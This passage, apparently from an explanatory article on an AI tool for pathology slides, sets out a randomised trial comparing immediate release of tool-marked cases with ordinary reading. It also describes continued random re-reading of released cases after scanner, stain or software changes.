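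If the tool did at least as well as the doctors, a trial could randomly assign marked cases to immediate release or ordinary reading and follow the patients. Only a trial that followed both groups could establish whether, in a country with too few pathologists, faster results and more time for difficult cases would prevent more harm than occasional missed diagnoses would cause. Laboratories that adopted the tool would still need to re-read a random sample of released cases, because the trial's findings might not hold after a change of scanner, stain or software version.
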